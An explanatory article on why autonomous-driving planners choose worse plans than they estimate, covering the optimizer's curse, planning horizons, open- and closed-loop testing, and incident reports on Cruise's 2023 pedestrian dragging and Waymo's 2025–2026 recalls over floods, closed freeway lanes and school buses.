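A planner compares many plans, picks the one with the lowest planned cost and repeats this about ten times a second. Both the selection and the repetition can turn small errors in sensing, vehicle response and prediction into a large gap between planned and realised cost.

### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Suppose a planner chooses among ten plans, each with a true cost of 10. Its estimate of each plan's cost has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which averages 6.9. The realised cost is still 10. With more plans to choose from, the lowest estimate falls further below the true cost on average.

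| Number of plans | Average planned cost of the chosen plan | Realised cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 10 | 6.5 |

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. If a planner's risk estimates are unbiased, the gap between actual and estimated risk averages zero over many drives for a single plan, but the plan with the lowest of many estimates is, on average, riskier than estimated.

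With N plans and an error standard deviation of σ, the average gap in this example is at most σ√(2 ln N). The gap grows slowly with N but in direct proportion to σ. Starting from 100 plans, halving the errors therefore reduces the gap to 2.5, while using only 10 plans reduces it to 3.1.

When all plans have the same true cost, the planned cost is wrong but the choice does no harm. The choice can do harm when the planner's estimates are much less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose its estimate for one familiar plan is exactly right, at 10. Unfamiliar alternatives have a true cost of 12, and the estimates for them have a standard deviation of 2. With one such alternative, the planner wrongly selects it 16% of the time. With nine, it wrongly selects one of them 79% of the time, so a wider search makes a worse choice more likely.

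In a real car, the errors of different plans are not independent. If the tracking software misplaces a van, every plan that passes the van on the same side has much the same error. An error that all plans share does not affect which plan is chosen. In the ten-plan example, a correlation of 0.75 between the errors would halve the average gap to 1.5. The 15 candidates of PDM-Closed differ only in target speed and position in the lane, so they probably share much of their error.

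A planner can also correct its estimates by weighting them as a Kalman filter does. If true costs vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors have the same standard deviation, the best guess for a plan with an estimated cost of 5 is 7.5, halfway back to the average. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, this corrects the planned cost without changing the ranking. Otherwise it can also change which plan the planner chooses, because it moves more uncertain estimates further toward the average. The correction works only if the size of the errors is known.

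### How much a wrong choice can cost

Regret is the difference between the cost of the plan the planner chose and the cost of the best plan it could have chosen. Let P(a) be the planned cost of plan a, R(a) its average realised cost, and G(a) = R(a) − P(a) its gap. Call the chosen plan c and the truly best plan b. Then

R(c) − R(b) = [P(c) − P(b)] + [G(c) − G(b)]

The planner chose c because its planned cost was the lowest, so the first bracket is zero or negative. This leaves

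regret ≤ G(c) − G(b) ≤ |G(c)| + |G(b)|

For example, suppose the best plan has a true cost of 10 and an estimated cost of 11, while another plan has a true cost of 12.5 and an estimated cost of 10.5. The planner chooses the second plan because its estimate is lower. The gaps are −1 and 2, so the bound is 3, and the actual regret is 2.5.

Only the errors at these two plans enter the bound. A planner can therefore choose a bad plan because it underestimates that plan's cost or overestimates the cost of the best one. A developer does not know in advance which two plans these will be.

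The same inequality explains the optimizer's curse. If the error for each plan averages zero, then G(b) averages zero too, because b does not depend on the planner's errors. The average of G(c) is then at least the average regret, which cannot be negative. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove both results for planning in a driving simulator. They warn that a planner tends to choose manoeuvres that its training data do not cover, because its model is most likely to overrate those.

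### Searching a learned model in simulated driving

Qu and colleagues' planner uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change if the car follows given commands. Ten times a second, the planner generates 135 sequences of commands for the next 1.6 seconds and scores the predicted results. It then generates a second set close to the best 16, scores those, takes a weighted average of the new best 16, and carries out the first command of that average. The simulator, CARLA, supplies the true positions of nearby road users, so sensor errors don't affect the planner.

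The researchers compared this planner with a network that imitates an expert driver's commands without searching. Both use the same trained model, and each drove 76 routes three times in dense traffic.

| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no search | 0.647 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Search | 0.620 | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| Search with a collision penalty | 0.702 | 12.7 | 4.3 |

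Searching did not improve the driving score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for collisions and other violations. The car got stuck less often and completed more of each route, but it ran four times as many red lights and many more stop signs. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern if the model underestimated the penalties for some manoeuvres. Other faults in the scoring could also produce it, since the comparison does not measure how far the planner underestimated the penalties for its choices.

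Qu and colleagues tried two main remedies before the car drove. The first was to train the world model on bad driving. They let 13 partly trained drivers make mistakes in the simulator, added noise to their commands, and made the expert brake too late or wait too long. The resulting 22 million time steps include 30,566 collisions. At every step, the expert recorded what the car should have done, so the model could learn what mistakes lead to and the imitating network could learn to recover from them.

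The second remedy was a separate estimate of collision risk, which the planner subtracted from a plan's score. In recordings, hard braking and danger tend to occur together, so a network could wrongly learn that braking causes collisions. The researchers therefore penalised the network in training whenever extra braking raised its predicted risk. Subtracting the risk estimate cut pedestrian collisions by 38% and raised the driving score by 0.08 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.13).

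### Evidence from other robots

Tests outside driving show more clearly how a planner chooses between plans, because researchers can run every candidate plan and compare its score with the real outcome. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, using simulated robots that push blocks, move cubes and navigate rooms. For each starting position, they saved 128 candidate plans and ran them all.

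Further training reduced the models' prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but it clearly improved the choice of plan in only seven. In one cube task, prediction error fell by 23% but the chosen plans were no better, because training had mainly removed errors that all the candidate plans shared. Adding more candidates kept improving the result when they were ranked by their true outcomes, but the benefit levelled off when they were ranked by their predicted outcomes.

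To reduce this problem, Lu and colleagues averaged the scores of three separately trained models and penalised plans on which the models disagreed. An error specific to one model then has less influence on which plan is chosen. In one block-pushing task, this raised the success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%, while a single model given three times as many candidates reached 89.3%. Across nine planned comparisons, the average gain was only half a percentage point. Models trained in the same way on the same data shared most of their errors, which averaging cannot remove.

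A planner can also fail because it never considers a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated this failure from bad scoring by having the planner score a plan already known to work. If the known plan scores better than every plan the planner tried, the search was at fault; otherwise, the scoring was.

In a block-pushing task, the search was at fault in 17 of 20 failures. In Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the scoring was at fault. The score ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when applied to predicted outcomes. Making the search four times larger improved real outcomes only in tasks where search had been the problem.

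The robot arm solved 127 of 168 new tasks by averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations, but at most 87 when it used the model to choose among demonstrations. Averaging would not be safe for a car, because some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and the average path may go straight through it.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tried to keep the optimiser from choosing plans that were wrongly predicted to earn high rewards or be completely safe. The planner estimated rewards beyond its horizon using only actions in the recorded data, and imposed a safety constraint at every step. In two simulated navigation tasks, 21% of its runs violated the safety limits, compared with 25% for two planners that sampled many more plans. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Younger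 included models with other settings.

In Younger's tests, over 90% of the violations followed a plan that the model had already marked as unsafe. Most failures came from having no safe plan available rather than from mistaking a dangerous plan for a safe one. The optimizer's curse follows mathematically from choosing among uncertain estimates, but how much harm it does depends on the model, the task and the candidate plans. None of these robot results quantifies that harm for cars.

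### When a plan ends too soon

A planner can make a poor choice even when its forecast is exactly right, because it adds up penalties only as far as its planning horizon. Suppose a car is behind a slow vehicle. Changing lanes adds a one-time penalty of 6, and staying behind adds 1 per time step. Over a five-step horizon, staying adds only 5, so the planner stays. It makes the same comparison every five steps and stays each time. After 15 steps, the total penalty is 15, but changing lanes at the start would have kept it to 6. The planner made this choice even though the predicted and realised penalties matched for every five-step plan.

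Planning farther ahead would fix this example, but it takes more computing time and relies on less certain forecasts of other road users. A common alternative is a terminal cost, an estimate of the cost the car will incur after the horizon. Here, a terminal cost of 10 for being stuck behind the slow vehicle would make the planner change lanes.

Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, tested a more radical alternative. They let the planner optimise a substitute cost, with different weights from the true objective, then scored the resulting drive with the true objective. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 85 sets of weights. The researchers tried each set in simulation and kept the one that gave the lowest true cost. The planner looked five steps ahead in drives of 15 or 20 steps.

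| Situation | Why the true objective did badly | What the substitute changed | Reduction in true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | The benefit of changing lanes came after the horizon | Penalised staying in the centre of the lane | 86% |
| Car in the way of a lane change | The optimiser did not find the option of slowing down to let it pass | Lowered the collision penalty and raised the penalty for being far from the right lane | 24% |
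| Car ahead undecided between two lanes | The planner ignored its ability to change its plan later | Lowered the lane-line penalty and raised the penalty for low speed | 49% |

The 49% reduction has little to do with the length of the horizon. The robot car was approaching a slow car straddling two lanes and equally likely to move into either. The best response was to keep going and take whichever lane became free. But the planner evaluated each plan as if the robot car would carry it out in full, whatever the other car did. Every plan to enter a lane therefore had a 50% chance of meeting the slow car, so the planner slowed down and picked a lane arbitrarily.

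For example, suppose slowing down and picking a lane costs 4, a blocked lane costs 10, and waiting a moment costs 1. If the planner treats "wait, then go left" as a fixed plan, with a 50% chance that the left lane is blocked, the expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so it slows down instead. But if the car waited, it would see which lane was free and the cost would be only 1. In terms of the regret bound, the planner has overestimated the cost of the best plan by 5. It may never discover this error, because it never tries that plan.

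The substitute cost made the car wait, but the planner had no representation of why waiting was useful. The race team in Abu Dhabi did something similar when it overstated its car's engine performance. A planner can also represent the later choice explicitly, as explained below.

A substitute that works in one situation can be dangerous in another. In the lane-change example, the best substitute had a lower collision penalty than the true objective, which would be a poor general rule. Jain and colleagues also tested their method on 24 starting positions not used to choose the weights. With the undecided car, substitutes chosen from fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the true objective. This is the optimizer's curse again, since the best of 85 substitutes on a few test drives may have scored well because of those particular drives. Substitutes chosen from more than five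 starting positions consistently did better than the true objective.

A terminal cost is easier to interpret. With the slow car ahead, a learned terminal cost reduced the true cost by 60%. Combining it with the substitute reduced the true cost by 80%, no better than the 86% from the substitute alone. Whichever method developers use, they still have to judge the finished drive by the true objective, because the score the planner optimises no longer estimates the true cost.

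### From a small deviation to an unfamiliar situation

Each new plan starts from wherever the car is, so an error in one plan changes the situation the next one must handle. The car can usually correct the error if the new situation resembles those the developers used to train or tune the system. Otherwise, the next plan may be worse and take the car further from those situations.

Networks that imitate human drivers are especially prone to enlarging small errors. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. Researchers have known of the problem since at least 1988, when Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle along a road.

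The time a car spends off course can grow faster than the length of the drive. Suppose a network makes a serious mistake in one time step out of 1,000 and stays off course until the drive ends because it has never seen the resulting situation. It spends about 5 steps off course on average in a drive of 100 steps, and about 19, nearly four times as many, in a drive of 200. A network that recovered in one step would average only 0.1 and 0.2. The ability to recover can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the error rate.

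### What open-loop tests miss

An open-loop test compares a system's plans with recorded driving without carrying them out. The recording continues unchanged whatever the system plans, so a bad plan can't put the car in a worse position, as it can in a closed-loop test, which carries the plans out.

Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but researchers have doubted them for years. In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues noted that such tests may not show how well a camera-based system drives. Dauner and colleagues found a similar mismatch in nuPlan in 2023. A simple network that used little more than the lane centreline and the car's own motion predicted the human driver's path very well but drove poorly in closed loop. PDM-Closed drove well even though it matched human paths badly.

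Part of the problem is the usual measure, the average distance between the points of a plan and the human driver's path. Suppose one plan runs smoothly 0.5 m to the left of the human path. Another has a point every half-second, alternately 0.3 m to the left and right of it. The second plan has the lower average error, but following it would require sideways accelerations of about 4.8 m/s² in alternating directions.

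Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found the mismatch in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that recreates realistic camera images from recorded drives. They measured how far the plans of VaVAM, an end-to-end driving network, were from the human driver's path. The plans were closer to that path in runs that ended in a collision (a median distance of 1.2 m) than in runs that the car completed (2.0 m).

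The result shows that being close to the human path is a poor sign of a safe drive. It does not show that imitating humans less closely makes a car safer, because the comparison covers one network on part of the nuScenes data, and the collisions may have happened in different kinds of scenes. Completed runs may also have given the car more time to move safely away from the human path.

A second test gives stronger evidence because it changes the plans themselves. Zhang and colleagues added a step that smooths each plan while keeping the car's recent motion and the plan's final point fixed. The step takes about 20 milliseconds and needs no new training. The table gives the results for VaVAM and another network, UniAD, in 34 scenes. The motion limits cover turning, acceleration and jerk.

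| Network | Change in average distance from human path | Points that break a motion limit | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | −0.03 m | 44% before, 0% after | 23.1 before, 39.6 after |
| UniAD | +0.03 m | 16% before, 0% after | 27.8 before, 37.3 after |

The closed-loop scores rose by 71% and 34%, but an open-loop test would have shown hardly any difference and would have rated UniAD's smoothed plans slightly worse.

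Much of the gain was in comfort. On the full set of 185 scenes, VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97 and its route completion rose from 40.9% to 45.2%, while its collision score improved only from 52 to 54. The smoothing also helped in AlpaSim, an Nvidia simulator whose score does not include comfort. There, VaVAM's score rose from 11.0 to 24.5 and the share of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, although the car left the road slightly more often.

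The smoothing helped least in HUGSIM's two hardest groups of scenes, where it added 1.2 and 2.7 points, compared with 36.2 in the easiest group. The smoothing cannot change where a plan ends, so it cannot add a stop that the network failed to plan, and it does not account for other road users.

Successive plans can also conflict. If ten plans are equally good and the errors in their scores change completely every cycle, the planner will switch to a different plan nine times out of ten. Qu and colleagues' basic search planner changed its acceleration command more than six times as much between steps as the imitation-only network did, partly because it generates its candidate plans at random.

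Kim and Kong (2026), in *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that two successive plans can each be close to the human path but differ enough in direction or speed to cause abrupt commands. They created extra training targets by smoothing expert drives with filters for five kinds of driving, such as cruising, turning and recovering from a deviation. A network trained with these targets scored 28.0% higher on 100 short simulated routes and had 62.3% fewer collisions per kilometre. The method changes only the training, so it adds no computation while the car is driving.

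### Driving with disturbed controls

Even closed-loop tests can be too easy. On the standard nuPlan test, several planners score about 90 out of 100, but the simulated car responds to commands much more predictably than a real one. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the simulated car's acceleration and steering to see which planners could recover.

They used two kinds of noise. The first was independent at every time step, like jitter. The second changed gradually, so an error in one direction tended to last about half a second, as it might in a crosswind. At the highest noise level, the independent noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 radians per second in steering rate and 1.5 m/s² in acceleration. They used the same numbers for the gradual noise, but their formula makes its long-run standard deviation only about half as large.

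They also tested the planners without noise in 1,182 scenes from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco. These scenes contained far more pedestrians and cyclists than the planners' training data. In all the tests in the table, other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Planner | Method | No noise | Independent noise | Lasting noise | New cities, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
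| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with added rules | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 |

CaRL and PLUTO differed by one point without noise and by almost 24 points with lasting noise. Lasting noise harmed every planner more than independent noise did, even though it was typically smaller. Independent errors partly cancel out, while lasting errors push the car steadily in one direction. In one example, the Diffusion Planner's car drifted out of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic.

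CaRL learned by driving in a simulator and receiving rewards or penalties for the results. During training, it tried many actions, including bad ones, and had to deal with the consequences. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that this taught it to recover. But its training reward also resembled the test score, and it was the only planner of its kind in the comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the reward, the closed-loop training and the network design.

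The planners failed in different ways in the new cities. CaRL and PDM-Closed each avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenes, but PDM-Closed covered only about half the human driver's distance, while CaRL covered 83%. The Diffusion Planner avoided at-fault collisions in 79% of scenes. A low score can therefore result from excessive caution or from dangerous driving.

The scores from the new cities are not directly comparable with the others, because Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several limits there, such as halving the minimum time to collision from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds. Even the recorded human drives scored only about 65 under the standard limits, compared with about 90 under the relaxed ones. Adding noise in the new cities lowered the scores further, but by fewer points than on the standard test, probably because the planners were already failing many of the scenes.

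### Learning from the planner's own mistakes

If a planner's choices lead it into unfamiliar situations, developers can collect training data in them. Qu and colleagues let their planner drive in the simulator for another million time steps, about 28 hours, and updated its model as it drove. The driving score rose from 0.702 to 0.768. Pedestrian collisions fell from 12.7 to 8.8 per 100 km and red-light violations from 4.3 to 1.3.

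Updating only the predictions of how the scene would change, and not the estimates of reward and collision risk, raised the score to just 0.719, which was not a significant improvement. Accurate predictions were not enough if the planner's estimates of reward and risk in the predicted scenes were still wrong.

The score rose only in the four towns where the planner had trained, and did not change in two towns where it had never driven. The extra experience seems to have corrected the planner's errors in situations it had already encountered, without improving its driving in new places.

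Qu and colleagues then found that only 2,896 of the 21,287 collisions they analysed in the original data involved pedestrians. They added 6.5 million time steps, including scenes in which pedestrians stepped in front of the car, and retrained the system. Pedestrian collisions in dense simulated traffic fell but still occurred 5.5 times per 100 km. The car also became more hesitant, getting stuck in 11.0% of runs, up from 6.6%, and the rise in its overall score was not significant.

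## Events the planner has no model for

Developers can write training scenes only for dangers they have seen or thought of. Eventually, a car on a real road meets something else, such as a pedestrian thrown into its lane by another vehicle. The fourth cause of the gap is the assumption that such events, which fall outside the planner's models, will not occur.

### Rare, missing and mishandled events

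A rare event can still be in the planner's model. Suppose that a parked van's door opens in one of every 1,000 passes, and that hitting it carries a penalty of 1,000. A planner that models doors opening at this rate adds 1 to the planned penalty for every pass, so its gap averages zero. A planner that treats vans as solid boxes adds nothing, so its gap averages 1 per pass.

The first planner may have the wrong probability, but developers can correct that number when they have more data. The second planner has no number to correct. Generating more possible futures from its model does not help either, because none of them contains an open door. Even direct evidence has no effect. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an event after new evidence as

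P(event | evidence) = P(evidence | event) × P(event) / P(evidence)

If the planner assigns an event a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Its forecast for the van therefore stays the same even if the van's door is already ajar.

Software can sometimes detect the effect of an event even when it cannot represent the cause. Many systems, for example, brake for any occupied space in their path, including space occupied by an open door. This protection comes late because the software cannot forecast where an object will go until it has detected the object.

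In other cases, the software detects the event but responds badly because a rule or weight ranks the wrong action first. A better sensor would not help. If the objective is at fault, there may be no gap between it and the outcome.

### Hazards without a broken part

None of these problems requires a component to fail. ISO 26262, a standard for carmakers, covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. It calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. The specification may leave something out, or a component may perform too poorly in some conditions, such as a camera facing a low sun.

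The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers confirm that the system handles them | Developers change the design or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No action needed | Developers search for them in tests and road data |

Developers aim to shrink the sets of known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can list the known scenarios and test them one by one, but they can only estimate how many unknown ones are left.

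"Known" here means known to the developers, even if the planner's model leaves it out. Everyone knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but Uber's software in Tempe did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines several timelines from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Parts of the investigators' reports are redacted, and Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

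The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, with a human-driven Nissan beside it in the inner lane. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi and then in front of the Nissan.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
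| −7.7 | Software predicts that she will cross the robotaxi's lane; robotaxi keeps accelerating | |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way | |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Software loses her track; brief detections continue until −0.3 | |
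| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | Software predicts an imminent collision with "occupied space" | |
| −0.25 | Software sends steering and braking commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her; software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Front left wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
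| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop | |
| 8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest after dragging her 20 feet (6 m) | 0 mph |

The robotaxi's cameras had a clear view of the woman and the Nissan, and its software had tracked both but did not account for a possible collision between them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, concludes that the software apparently had no way to represent an impact between two other road users or to predict the result. None of its forecasts therefore included the path she took. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her, and the robotaxi gently began to speed up again.

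The investigators found that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, when she entered its lane. The stopping-distance formula gives a similar answer, since a car travelling at 18.4 mph and decelerating at 7 m/s² needs 4.8 m to stop. She was 6.6 m away, which left 1.7 m to spare, enough for a delay of about 0.2 seconds before braking. The software took 0.53 seconds to send a braking command, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it reached her.

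A limit of 0.2 seconds is hard to meet even for a computer. The investigators thought that a human driver could not have reacted in time, and Koopman acknowledges that reacting faster can mean braking for more false alarms. He adds that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm.

The robotaxi's earlier acceleration is easier to criticise. It gained 8 mph while the woman was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left the car less time to stop when she came back into its lane a few seconds later. If it had still been travelling at 13.5 mph at the same distance from her, it could have stopped short of her even with a delay of 0.65 seconds before braking, which is longer than the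 software's actual delay.

Cruise staff called the sequence of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a vehicle to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. In ISO 21448's terms, they disagree about whether a competent developer would have classed this scenario as known before it happened. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the crash fits the standard's idea of a functional insufficiency.

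### How a minimal risk condition caused harm

The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it, then tried to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated car is designed to reach after a fault or crash. Koopman points out that the engineering document defining the term does not require the lowest possible risk. A car can be stopped and stable at the kerb, in a traffic lane or with a person underneath it.

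According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either kept the car where it was after a collision or pulled it out of traffic, depending on who was involved, which part of the car had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. It determined these from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. But the woman was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar, and the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over.

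The software was also wrong about which lane the car was in, and this mapping error contributed to the decision to move. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable, so a car must behave safely despite them.

The robotaxi stood still for about 0.05 seconds. Remote assistance staff in Arizona had a video connection within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was dragging the woman. Her lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

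The software had no model of a person trapped under the car. However, her body was resisting the car's movement, which made a front wheel spin, and a general check on the wheels detected this. The software treated the spin as a fault in the car's ability to move and gradually brought the car to a halt. This limited the harm, because the manoeuvre might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

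Moving out of traffic is often sensible, because a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Suppose that waiting in the lane for a remote assistant carries a penalty of 1 and dragging a person carries a penalty of 1,000. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.1%. The chance was far higher here, because the robotaxi had just struck an object that its software had classified as a presumed pedestrian. But the software treated its diagnosis of a side impact as certain, just as a certainty-equivalent planner treats a single position estimate as exact.

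Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Koopman attributes the suspension mainly to Cruise's failure to tell regulators about the dragging.

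### A flooded road

Waymo's incidents in 2025 and 2026 caused less harm, and in several of them the car had detected what was in front of it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on.

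The report also describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads. It leaves the cause blank, so there is no public official explanation of why the software slowed the vehicles rather than stopping them. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to their maps. These restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flood but don't change how it responds to one. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, describes the permanent remedy as still under development.

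### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried several times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the incidents of April and May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which summarises a later recall filing, is the source of the autumn figures.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
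| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, six cases of driving past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updated the software on 6 November |
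| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | Stopped all freeway driving |

Waymo attributes the May incidents to its software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a perception failure. In the second, the car may have recognised the closure but responded wrongly by entering it. The report does not break down the seven cars by cause.

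The June update addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned closures and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered a closure. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) reports that the 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but that three cars drove into coned-off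 lanes a few days later.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting on 11 November. The department cited the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the US, affecting the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

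On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries, and at the end of the month it was still working on a remedy. Waymo filed a second recall the same day over police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

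### Stopped school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause unusually clearly.

Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. These features had caused no known trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 made them dangerous by changing how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way.

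Waymo identified the first such case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way.

That did not end the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents in late 2025. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about software updates. Some cars did not receive the fix until 17 November, so those five are weak evidence against it. Incidents in 2026 are stronger evidence that it was not enough.

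On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up children. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), states that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended.

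The car had stopped correctly, and its software had sent the right query. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the documented sequence differs from the one Waymo fixed in November, in which the software itself decided to move. Fixing one cause of a violation can leave other causes in place. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents came after Waymo had reported the fix complete. NHTSA also intends to find out what caused those later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). A citation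 requires someone to notice and report the violation, so the citation count is only a rough measure of violations.

### Waymo's crash record

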